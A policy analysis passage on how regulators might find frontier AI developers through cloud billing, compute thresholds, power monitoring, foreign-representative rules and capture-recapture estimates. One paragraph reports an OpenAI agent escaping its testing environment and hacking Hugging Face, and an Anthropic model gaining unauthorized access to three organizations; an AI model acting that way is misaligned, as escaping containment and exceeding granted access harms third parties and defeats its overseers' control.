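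| What the government learns | The identity of foreign customers training large models, and details of the run | Customers and transactions that could pose a security risk | Whatever license applications and monthly reports contain |
| Status in December 2026 | Never in force | Expired in January 2025 | In force, with comments open until January 19, 2027 |

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

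Researchers had proposed using cloud providers to monitor frontier AI before any of these texts appeared. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) called on the US government to set an adjustable compute threshold and to require providers to keep records and report high-risk customers. A provider would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Heim and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examining whether providers could verify customers' identities, account for their compute use, and classify their workloads, for example by distinguishing training from other uses.

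| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and payment details | Who signed and who pays | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Chip-hours billed | The most computation the customer can have done | Whether it trained one model, trained several or served users |
| Volume and pattern of network traffic | Whether thousands of chips are working on one job | Whose job it is |
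| Electricity use over time | Whether the chips are probably training a model | How large the model is |

Chip-hours are the most useful of these records because they can rule out nearly all customers. Performing 10^26 operations on H100s takes at least about 14 million chip-hours, even at full 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization it takes 35 million, the amount the imaginary subsidiary is renting. If the provider had to send a warning at a quarter of the minimum, or 3.5 million chip-hours, it would send one 18 days into the six-month run. An ordinary customer would have to use 400 H100s all year to reach that level.

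A provider can't tell from chip-hours alone whether a large customer is training a model. A company could use 35 million chip-hours just serving a popular chatbot. Network traffic helps distinguish training from serving, because chips training one model must constantly exchange results, while copies of a finished model can work mostly on their own. The provider can measure this traffic without reading its contents.

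Training also uses more electricity, because its backward step requires additional operations. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect that training will remain detectable even if the customer tries to disguise it.

### Resellers, split accounts and private clusters

A reseller makes it harder to identify the customer, but it can't easily hide the size of the job. The imaginary American provider owns the network in its data center, so it can see that 8,000 chips in the reseller's account are working as one group, even if it doesn't know for whom. If the reseller says it has 200 small customers, the provider can see that the traffic doesn't match that claim, and it would have trouble ignoring the mismatch under the "knowledge" standard. Resellers are a bigger problem when there are several in a row, since each company has to collect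 the information honestly and pass it on. It would help to bar anyone from reselling more than a few hundred chips to another reseller without the provider's consent.

A customer can also divide its work among several providers, either at the same time or in turn. For example, it can train a model halfway with one provider, copy the files and continue with another. If the imaginary subsidiary used four providers in turn, it would use about 8.8 million chip-hours at each, so all four would send a warning at 3.5 million. It would need about ten providers to avoid every warning. A lower warning level would make evasion harder, but it would also lead to more reports about ordinary customers.

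The warnings help only if someone combines them. The four accounts may belong to subsidiaries in different countries, so each provider would have to report the customer's ultimate parent company, preferably with its registration number, because spellings of company names vary. A foreign provider may have no duty to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer turned away by one provider can go to others in different jurisdictions, and that a workload spread across several providers is harder to classify.

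Researchers disagree about how much depends on that classification. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that it is possible to detect customers who split their training to stay below a reporting threshold. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, this detection fails if customers can disguise training as something else. That is a serious weakness if providers report only the chip-hours they classify as training. If they report all chip-hours above the warning level, disguising training gains the customer very little, because the regulator still sees the total. The regulator would then have to question some large customers that only run models for users, but few companies rent that much computing power.

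Customer identification reveals little about a developer that trains on its own machines. Google, Meta and SpaceX all own large clusters, and no outside provider bills them for using these. Chip sellers could report how many chips such a developer bought, but not what it did with them. To learn that, a regulator would need either the developer's own records or measurements that the developer can't alter.

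Electricity meters may help show when a data center is training AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the regular rhythm training produces in a whole facility's power use. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight hiding strategies tested helped, and the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. That strategy also seems to use much more compute, since in small-scale tests it needed roughly twice as much or more for the same result.

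These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data, and a real site may run many jobs at once. The regulator would also have to know about the site before it could install a meter. A meter is therefore better for checking an owner's claim that a known cluster only serves users than for finding an unknown developer.

### Costs, competition and privacy

The most practical objection to customer identification is that it burdens many people who will never train a large model. The 2024 proposal counted free trials as cloud services, so a student in Brazil would have had to prove her identity before trying out a small server. Providers with an approved program for deterring abuse could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks, but they would still have had to set up that program.

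The burden came from the 2021 order's concern with hackers, who need very few machines. A scheme for finding frontier developers could ignore small accounts, and Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that would spare developers outside frontier AI. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer would owe $7 million by the time it reached the warning level of 3.5 million chip-hours. Providers already have good reason to identify a customer who owes that much.

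The export rule burdens fewer companies but could burden each of them more. An operator that misjudges a customer's ownership risks an export violation, and Morrison Foerster warns that operators with several sites may need to separate the computing power serving Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. It suggests that companies use the comment period to raise issues such as the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

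American providers can also object that foreign customers will move to competitors that ask fewer questions. The 2024 proposal partly recognized this risk by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consider, before restricting accounts from a particular country, whether doing so would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. The objection is much weaker against the export rule, which applies wherever the chips are and so covers a Malaysian provider as well as an American one. A customer could avoid it only by using chips outside US control, which are scarcer and mostly less efficient. Identity checks on cloud customers don't have the same reach, so they would work better if other countries with large data centers adopted them too.

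Some records raise stronger privacy objections than others. Access logs, which list internet addresses with the date and time of each access, can reveal where and when an employee works. The U.S. Department of Commerce would have required providers to restrict these logs to staff who needed them, but it set only a minimum period for keeping them, so a provider could have kept them indefinitely. A regulator looking for developers has little use for access logs. It needs the customer's name, its parent company, the number of chip-hours and the data center, nearly all of which a provider already has for billing.

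Developers may worry more about commercial secrets than about personal data. Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic and also compete with it, and neither should have a legal excuse to study what Anthropic is training. Workload classification could give them one, because it requires a provider to examine a rival's traffic and power use closely. Reporting only chip-hours avoids most of this problem, because providers already count them. The regulator could then ask the customer what the chips were used for, without the provider seeing the answer.

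## Which developers slip past

Some developers stay off a regulator's list because the regulator hasn't heard of them or doesn't know that they train large models. Customer checks, satellite images and tips can uncover these companies, but these methods don't help with a famous developer in Hangzhou that ignores the regulator's letters. In a few cases, the law doesn't cover a well-known company.

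| Group | Example | Does the regulator know the name? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign developers | DeepSeek | Yes | Fines are hard to collect abroad |
| Open-weight developers | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Yes | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Companies that modify open weights | Mostly small firms | Seldom | Little compute, no filing |
| Well-funded labs with little revenue | Safe Superintelligence | Yes | Size tests based on revenue |
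| Companies that keep their models in-house | A trading firm with its own cluster | Often not | No release to notice |
| Government and military projects | National laboratories | In part | Legal definitions and secrecy |
| Training spread over many sites | Volunteer networks | Usually | No single owner or building |

### What ties a foreign developer to a law

California's SB 53 isn't limited to developers based in the state. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish commentary, California will probably apply the law to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with its other laws when a business has enough contact with the state. A Chinese lab with paying subscribers in Los Angeles would probably be covered. A lab that only posts its weights for download could more easily argue that it does no business in California.

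| Law | What ties a foreign developer to it | Local contact |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enough business in the state | None |
| New York RAISE Act | A frontier model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Three named contacts for large developers, with no rule on where they live |
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Authorized representative, with an exemption for some open-source models |
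| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Activity that affects the Korean market or Korean users | Domestic representative above certain revenue or user numbers |
| Blackburn draft (US) | Making an AI product available in the United States | Agent resident in the United States |

New York's disclosure rule, as summarized by the insurance publisher IRMI, does not stop a foreign developer from filing from abroad. If the developer doesn't file, the state can fine it, but courts seldom enforce another country's penalties, so in practice the state can collect only from what the developer owns in the United States.

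The EU's rules cover more developers, regardless of where they have their headquarters. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a model on the EU market when it first offers the model there, whether through a cloud service, an app, a website or a free download. If the developer supplies the model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the original developer still counts as the provider unless it has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the product's maker becomes the provider.

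Some developers exclude the EU from their model licenses. The license for several of Tencent's Hunyuan models states that it does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. A European firm that built one of these models into a product anyway would take on the provider's duties. The AI Office could hold the firm to those duties, but the firm wouldn't have trained the model and might not know how much compute the training took.

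A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorized representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, the representative checks the provider's technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, which could warn officials of a problem that no other filing would reveal. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that these duties go well beyond passing on correspondence and add to a foreign provider's costs and liability. The firm also finds the boundary between intended and incidental use in the EU uncertain, so a small foreign developer may not know whether the Act covers it.

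The AI Office assumed in its first formal information requests that providers had already appointed a representative, according to Mätzler, whose firm acts as one for AI companies. A developer that ignores the Act will not have appointed one. The Commission can still write to it directly, though Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that a company that doesn't reply risks a fine only after a second request. The Commission's recipients included developers that had not published a summary of their training data, but it can notice a missing summary only if it knows the model exists.

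South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses size to decide which foreign companies need a domestic representative. A company without a Korean office must appoint one if its worldwide revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), if its AI services earned at least 10 billion won (about $7 million), or if it averaged a million daily users in Korea. The user test is a good idea because officials can estimate an app's popularity without seeing its maker's accounts, but it misses a developer whose model Koreans download and run on their own machines. The maximum fine for not appointing a representative is 30 million won, roughly equal to three weeks of New York's daily fine.

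Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposes something similar for the United States in *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act). Before offering a covered AI product to Americans, a foreign developer would have to name an agent who lives in the country, can accept legal papers, and agrees in writing to serve. The attorney general would receive the full legal name and address of both the developer and the agent, be notified of any change within 15 days, and publish a register of agents.

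The registered legal name would let officials match brands to companies, at least for developers that comply. The form would not cover compute or data centers, so officials would still have to work out which of the foreign companies train frontier models. A developer that named no agent could not deploy its products in the country. The attorney general could ask a court to stop it, but the registration provisions contain no fine. A court order could take a foreign chatbot off American app stores, but it would do little about weights that thousands of Americans had already copied.

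Another part of Blackburn's draft may be more effective. If a court has no power over the developer, an injured person could hold the company that deployed the product liable instead, and that company could try to recover the money from the developer. American firms would have good reason to ask a foreign supplier who it is and whether it has an agent before building on its model. They could not expect to recover much from a developer that had never answered an American court, and many would probably choose another supplier. The rule applies only after someone has suffered harm and sued, so it wouldn't help officials during training.

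### What Chinese developers have signed and filed

A foreign regulator can easily name the leading Chinese developers. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed the releases of nine of them: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Tencent and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). Seven of the nine signed the Chinese industry commitments, and two signed the Seoul commitments. None is on the published list of signatories to the EU code.

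The companies publish little about safety. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found test results that it could match to a specific model for only 31. Only nine had results available by the day of release. Many of the 857 were probably small models for which no law anywhere requires such tests, and the companies may have tested in private. Still, a regulator would learn almost nothing about these developers from their own publications.

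Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes the names of services and the companies behind them. The list had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. It is a free source of registered company names and can include developers that have never sought foreign customers. But it covers only services open to the public, gives no compute figures, and doesn't separate frontier developers from firms that have added a chat interface to someone else's model.

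DeepSeek went further in December 2026 by publishing an internal policy on systemic risk. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy sorts the company's unreleased models into three risk tiers and names four main dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The safety chapter of the EU code lists nearly the same four dangers. DeepSeek may therefore have written the policy with the AI Act in mind, though the policy alone doesn't show that the company has notified the Commission of any model.

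The AI Office knows about DeepSeek. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document saying that officials were watching the company closely over possible government surveillance, military applications and misuse. Other European authorities had acted earlier. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, describe unprecedented scrutiny after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app that month, but Italians could still download the weights. *DeepSeek One Year Later* concludes that such measures protected Western citizens from a service with documented failings, but argues that driving DeepSeek out of Europe may mostly have cleared the way for American competitors. Expulsion also makes it harder for a regulator to compile its list, because a company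 with no European business has no reason to answer the regulator's questions.

Chinese developers that rent chips abroad leave some evidence outside China. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the United States banned their export. Foreign operators would therefore have had billing records for Alibaba and ByteDance but nothing on DeepSeek. The report doesn't show what share of their computing the two companies rented, and they may have used some of the rented chips to serve customers rather than train models.

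The American remote-access rule of November 2026 gives these operators a reason to ask who a customer's ultimate parent company is. It could also leave regulators knowing less, because a developer that loses its rented chips may move the work to Chinese data centers, where no foreign official can check the customer's name. The US government may accept that loss of information in order to slow Chinese AI, but the same rule can't be relied on both to keep Chinese companies out of foreign data centers and to track what they train there.

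### An open-weight model just under the line

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which it released in April 2026, for anyone to apply the compute formula. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^12 ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is about 94 times the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. It is less than a tenth of the American threshold, so on this estimate the model doesn't make DeepSeek a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois. It is also just short of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the formula leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, which both count in the EU, and about 6% more compute would take the total past that threshold.

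That 6% would change what DeepSeek has to do. The European Commission exempts providers of open-source models from appointing a representative and from keeping technical documentation for the AI Office, unless the model has systemic risk. If V4-Pro stayed below the threshold and met the other conditions, DeepSeek would need neither, though it would still have to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Above the threshold, it would need a representative and would have to notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can find out whether V4-Pro is above the threshold only by asking DeepSeek for its records. A representative in Europe would be the natural person to ask, but under the exemption DeepSeek would not have to appoint one.

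To qualify for the exemption, a model's license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only license doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to buy a separate license. A developer can also lose the exemption by offering the model only on its own paid platform. These terms are public, so an official can check them in an afternoon.

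The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's compute threshold, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's sudden rise in early 2025 also led European policymakers to consider changing the EU's compute threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

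Those US tests also show that open weights give a regulator one great advantage, because officials can download the model and examine it without anyone's permission. The EU can then use the results to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The American state laws have no equivalent, and a state that wanted one would have to add a capability test to its definition. Either approach has a timing weakness, because other people already have copies of a released model by the time officials have tested it.

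### Copies, modifications and distilled models

When a developer uploads a model to a site run by someone else, the European Commission treats the developer, not the site, as the provider. Someone who later reposts the files is not the first to make the model available, so responsibility should stay with the developer. This keeps the list of covered developers short, but if the Commission asked the developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the developer could delete only its own copy.

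Under the EU's one-third rule for modifiers, a company that modified V4-Pro would become a provider once it had used about 3.1 × 10^24 operations. That is about 1.1 million hours of H100 time at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, which would cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The European Commission concedes that few modifications are now this large and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. A modifier that crosses this threshold has to document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

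The rule works well for companies that build a substantially new model on an old one, but poorly for small, dangerous changes, because fine-tuning away a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. It can also miss a series of changes. If three companies in turn each download the previous version and add 30% to its compute, the final model will have used about 2.2 times the compute of the original, but none of the companies will have become a provider.

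Regulators mostly don't know who modifies open-weight models. A modest fine-tuning run doesn't stand out in a cloud provider's billing records, and no law requires the company doing it to file anything. The sites that host open-weight models could report the most downloaded derivatives of the largest models, along with the accounts that posted them. This would find popular modifications but not those a company keeps to itself, and download counts don't show how much compute a modification used. It would make more sense to run safety tests on the popular derivatives than to register everyone who makes one.

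Distilled models are harder to cover with a compute threshold, because a developer can get much of a large model's ability without repeating its training. Developers normally spend a lot of compute letting a model try many approaches to a problem and reinforcing the ones that work. Training a smaller model on the finished answers skips most of that search. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, this stage would take about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, roughly a seventeenth of 3.3 × 10^22, the lowest compute figure the EU uses to decide whether a modifier has become a provider.

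Developers usually have legitimate reasons for distilling a model. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, calls distillation a standard way to make large models practical for businesses. It helped test distilled DeepSeek models against EU requirements and found that they limited toxic content well but fell short on cybersecurity and bias. A regulator therefore can't assume that a distilled model behaves like the one it learned from, even if the original model's developer has complied with the law.

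Developers of the stronger models can sometimes detect distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Reports like this could help a regulator decide which companies to ask about their training data. But they come from a competitor, they show what data was collected but not what model resulted, and they can't cover cases where the stronger model is open-weight and the developer training on its outputs runs it on its own machines. A simpler step would be to require covered developers to name any outside model that produced a large share of their training data. This would not reach developers below the compute threshold, who are the most likely to rely on distillation.

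### Money without revenue

Safe Superintelligence, which is on none of the voluntary lists, raised $1 billion in 2024 and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025 without selling a product. At $2 an hour, the 35 million H100-hours needed for a frontier run would cost $70 million, a small part of its funds. It is not publicly known whether the company has carried out such a run. Even if it has, its lack of revenue would keep it out of New York's and Illinois's registers.

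DeepSeek shows how complicated these tests can get. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that the company was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with Tencent's backing. Tencent's revenue would count toward an American size test only if its stake gave it control of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count because the two companies are under common control. Both companies are private, so a state official in Albany would struggle to add up their revenue, but would need to do so only if DeepSeek had crossed the compute threshold.

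These companies are easy to find, because fundraising on this scale makes the news. American start-ups that raise money privately also normally file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. A regulator could check these notices for AI companies that had raised more than, say, $500 million, and ask each for the compute of its largest model. Form D doesn't show what the money will buy, and a company that raises all its money abroad doesn't file one. The law would still need to change, because a start-up that answered honestly would remain outside the large-developer duties.

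### Models that never leave the company

Outside estimates of training compute are little help when a developer uses a model only internally, so a regulator relies mainly on what the law requires the developer to report.

The state laws cover such models if the developer is large. California and Illinois require the regular risk summaries, and New York requires a large developer's safety plan to cover internal use, including the danger that a model evades oversight. But the public transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, and according to IRMI's summary, sharing a model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A smaller frontier developer can therefore train a model, use it for years and have outsiders test it without having to report on it to anyone.

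The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the market. Under the European Commission's reading, this includes models a company uses internally, if the use is essential to a product or service it provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trained a general-purpose model and used it to decide Europeans' claims would be covered. An AI developer that uses a model only to design its next one has a better case for being outside the Act, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

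In 2026, the EU AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, officials had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. If it does not, the AI Office could lack the power to require answers about a model in testing, even when it knows which developer to ask.

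For a known developer, the regulator could ask for a list of every training run above the threshold, whether or not the model was released, and compare it with the chip-hours the company used. This comparison could miss a large undisclosed run. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 imply that final runs of released models used only about a tenth of its research computing. An undisclosed run as large as all of those combined would use about a ninth of the rest, and the company could describe it as experiments. To find it, the regulator would need to check the logs of individual jobs or hear from an employee willing to talk.

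A company outside the AI industry is more likely to escape notice altogether. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before DeepSeek existed. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, that cluster could perform 10^25 operations in about three months but would need two and a half years to perform 10^26. Few AI officials in 2022 would have thought to contact a Chinese hedge fund. Today, trading firms, drug companies and carmakers can buy chips much faster than the A100.

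Most of these companies train specialized models, which the American laws don't cover. To find the exceptions, a regulator could ask chip sellers for their largest customers outside the usual AI companies, then send each customer a one-page letter asking whether it trains general-purpose models. Companies that rent chips through resellers wouldn't appear in the sellers' records, so cloud providers would have to answer the same request. Most companies would truthfully answer no, and the process would take little effort for anyone involved.

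### Government and military projects

New York's and Illinois's definitions of a "person" appear to exclude government laboratories, and a state would have trouble regulating the federal government anyway. The laws would cover a private contractor that trained a frontier model for the military if it met the other tests. But DLA Piper and IRMI report that the California and New York laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A covered contractor could therefore leave the model's military use out of its risk assessments.

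The EU AI Act's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities and agencies, so a ministry that released a general-purpose model commercially would have the same duties as a company. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the AI Office has the least power to examine the projects that governments most want to hide.

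Civilian public projects are easy to find, and some are getting large. Switzerland's federal technical universities and national supercomputing center trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 2025. By the usual formula, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, not far below the EU threshold. In the United States, the Energy Department and Nvidia announced plans in October 2025 for Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. If each chip performs like about 2.5 H100s, Solstice could perform 10^26 operations in under six days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization. Laboratory scientists will use it mostly for other work, but no American frontier law would require them to tell a regulator if they used it for a week to train a large language model.

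Secret projects are hard to identify even if their buildings show up in satellite images, because the suppliers who could explain what is inside have probably signed confidentiality agreements. The best available remedy is for a government to keep a classified list of its own runs, using the same thresholds, and let a few cleared officials at the regulator see it. The regulator could then at least distinguish its own government's clusters from a private company's unexplained cluster. It would still depend on defense agencies to be candid, and it would learn about foreign military projects only if intelligence agencies shared what they knew.

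### Training spread over many sites

Large companies already train single models in more than one data center. Google reported that it trained Gemini Ultra across several sites in 2023, and OpenAI said it had pre-trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centers at once. Epoch AI estimates that both runs used at least five times the EU's compute threshold. Splitting a run this way doesn't hide the developer, since the company has announced its model and usually rents from a few big providers. But an inspector at one site would see only part of the run, and a threshold that applies to single clusters could miss the run entirely.

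Training runs over the ordinary internet, on chips owned by many different people, are still much smaller. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. In early 2026, a network called Templar finished training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That run is among the largest of this kind to be publicized.

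| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10^22 | 170 times smaller |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times smaller |
| Gemini Ultra (2023), several company sites | 5 × 10^25 | 5 times larger |
| GPT-4.5 (2025), several company sites | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6 times larger |

The two internet runs were about 16 months apart, and the second was eight times larger. If that pace continued, a volunteer network would pass 10^25 in early 2028. That forecast rests on only two runs, though, and slow connections between the machines may become a bigger problem as the models grow. Hardware would not be much of an obstacle. About 2,100 H100s running at 30% of their 16-bit speed could reach 10^25 in six months, and a few hundred owners with one server each could supply that many.

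None of those owners would have enough chips to appear in an energy register, trigger a cloud provider's warning or need a building identifiable by satellite. So far this has mattered little, because the projects recruit volunteers and announce their results publicly, and a regulator can find them online.

Deciding who is responsible for a model is harder when many people or organizations develop it together. The European Commission says that when a group has a model developed this way, the coordinator is usually the provider, although sometimes the group itself is. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so a volunteer network could in principle count as one developer. But the network would probably have too little revenue to count as a large developer, in which case it would not have to register even if its model passed 10^26 operations. The EU's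 rule is more useful because it identifies a particular party. It works well when a start-up like Prime Intellect runs the project, but less well when participants join through open software that no company controls. In that case, officials might have to start with whoever publishes the finished weights.

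## Estimating how much the list misses

A regulator can't directly count the developers it has missed, even if it knows which kinds it tends to miss. But it can roughly estimate the number by checking how much its sources overlap and whether it can account for the world's AI chips. It can also record how often it unexpectedly learns of a developer that wasn't on its list.

### Developers or computing power

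Coverage can mean the share of developers on the list or the share of computing power they use, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the regulator has listed ten of 20 frontier developers, and those ten together use 950,000 H100s. The other ten use 5,000 each. The list then covers half of the developers and 95% of the computing power. Yet at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization, each missing developer could train a frontier model in about ten months.

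The share of developers is the better measure for enforcing the law, because every covered company owes its own safety plan and incident reports. The share of computing power is more useful for tracking the industry's growth or deciding which data centers to inspect first. Publishing only the share of computing power would make the list look nearly complete, even if it missed many developers.

The estimate of how much the list misses also depends on what the list is compared with. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) checked the dataset that became Epoch AI's list of computing clusters against several totals as of early 2025.

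| Compared with | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| All AI chips produced | About 10% |
| Google's own AI chips | Less than 4% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Apple's H100s | None |
| Clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs | About half |

The dataset covers the largest training runs best because companies like to publicize their biggest clusters. Google had less reason than Nvidia to announce where its chips went, since at the time it used them only in its own data centers and Nvidia was looking for customers.

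No government appears to have published a coverage estimate for frontier developers, by either measure. The European Commission's statement that "most" of the relevant providers have signed its code comes closest, but gives no number. The 46% estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, is for computing power, not developers.

### Comparing overlapping lists

Statisticians can use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many names are missing from both. They call this capture-recapture, after the practice of marking wild animals, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

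Suppose 12 developers have registered and outside estimates of training compute point to 20, with ten companies on both lists. The outside search therefore found ten of the 12 registered developers, or 83%. If it found the same share of the unregistered ones, its 20 names are 83% of the total:

12 × 20 / 10 = 24

| | Found from outside | Not found from outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 10 | 2 | 12 |
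| Not registered | 10 | 2 (estimated) | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The two lists together have 22 different names, so about two developers are on neither.

The US Census Bureau uses this formula to check its population count, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains. The bureau surveys a sample of blocks again and matches the people it finds to their census records. In 2020 the national total came within 0.24% of the survey's estimate, even though the census had missed 5.8% of people, because duplicates and records that the bureau had filled in by estimation offset most of the omissions. Hispanic people were undercounted by about 5%, while non-Hispanic white people were overcounted by 1.6%. Similarly, a regulator's list of 20 developers could be the right length but wrongly include four developers and omit four others.

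Farms are a closer comparison because they are businesses. The US Department of Agriculture builds a mailing list of about 2.9 million possible farms from sources such as producer associations and veterinarians' lists, according to its *Census of Agriculture Methodology*. Separately, its staff visit thousands of sampled areas of land and record the farms they find, whether or not those farms are on the mailing list. The farms missing from the list tend to be small, and some are too small to appear in any agricultural source.

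#### Why the estimate can be too low

*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) sets out three usual assumptions: the lists are independent, the population doesn't change between them, and everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list. None of these assumptions holds for frontier developers. New companies cross the compute threshold every few months, and OpenAI is far easier to find than a trading firm with its own cluster.

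The largest error comes from the lack of independence between the lists. If ten more developers neither registered nor published anything about their models, they would appear on neither list, and every number in the example would stay the same. The regulator would still calculate a total of 24 when the true figure was 34.

Wolter (1986), in *Capture-Recapture Estimation in the Presence of a Known Sex Ratio*, noted that statisticians had been citing this problem for more than 30 years. His solution for the census used a known ratio of men to women, but nobody has a comparable fact about AI developers. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) finds that in public health and demography, people on one list are often more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimated total too low.

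The same bias probably affects the lists that already exist. Of the 12 developers that Epoch AI had linked to models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, all but Saudi Aramco had signed at least one set of voluntary commitments. This 92% overlap probably overstates how complete the signatory lists are, because companies that sign public commitments also tend to publish enough for researchers to notice them. The overlap would be high even if Epoch's data and the signatory lists both missed several developers that publish little.

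New York's public register could add to the problem. If outside researchers use it to decide which companies to examine, the overlap between the two lists will grow and the estimated gap will shrink, even though nobody has found another unregistered developer. The Census Bureau keeps its survey separate from the census for this reason, and compiles a new list of addresses for it. A regulator could similarly save a dated copy of the outside list before publishing its own.

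A source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as cloud providers' billing records, would also help. Suppose these records identify eight frontier developers, six of them already among the 22 known names. The known names then include three quarters of the developers in the new source, which suggests a total of about 29, with seven missing instead of two. The first estimate would then look too low, although billing records would still miss developers that own their machines.

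#### Why small numbers make it rough

With so few developers, one more or one fewer match changes the estimate a lot. In the table, the lists stay at 12 and 20 names and only the overlap changes.

| Names on both lists | Estimated total | Different names known | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 9 | 26.7 | 23 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| 11 | 21.8 | 21 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

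An official who didn't realize that Beijing Volcano Engine Technology was part of ByteDance could miss a match this way, which would nearly double the estimated gap. Counting companies that don't belong also inflates the estimate. If four of the ten unregistered companies in the original example had stayed below the threshold, the estimated total would fall from 24 to about 19.

Even with perfect matching and independent lists, the usual formula gives a standard error of about two developers, so the list could be missing anywhere from none to about six. A regulator could use this estimate to tell whether it is missing a handful of developers or dozens, but the estimate isn't precise enough to show whether the list improved from one year to the next.

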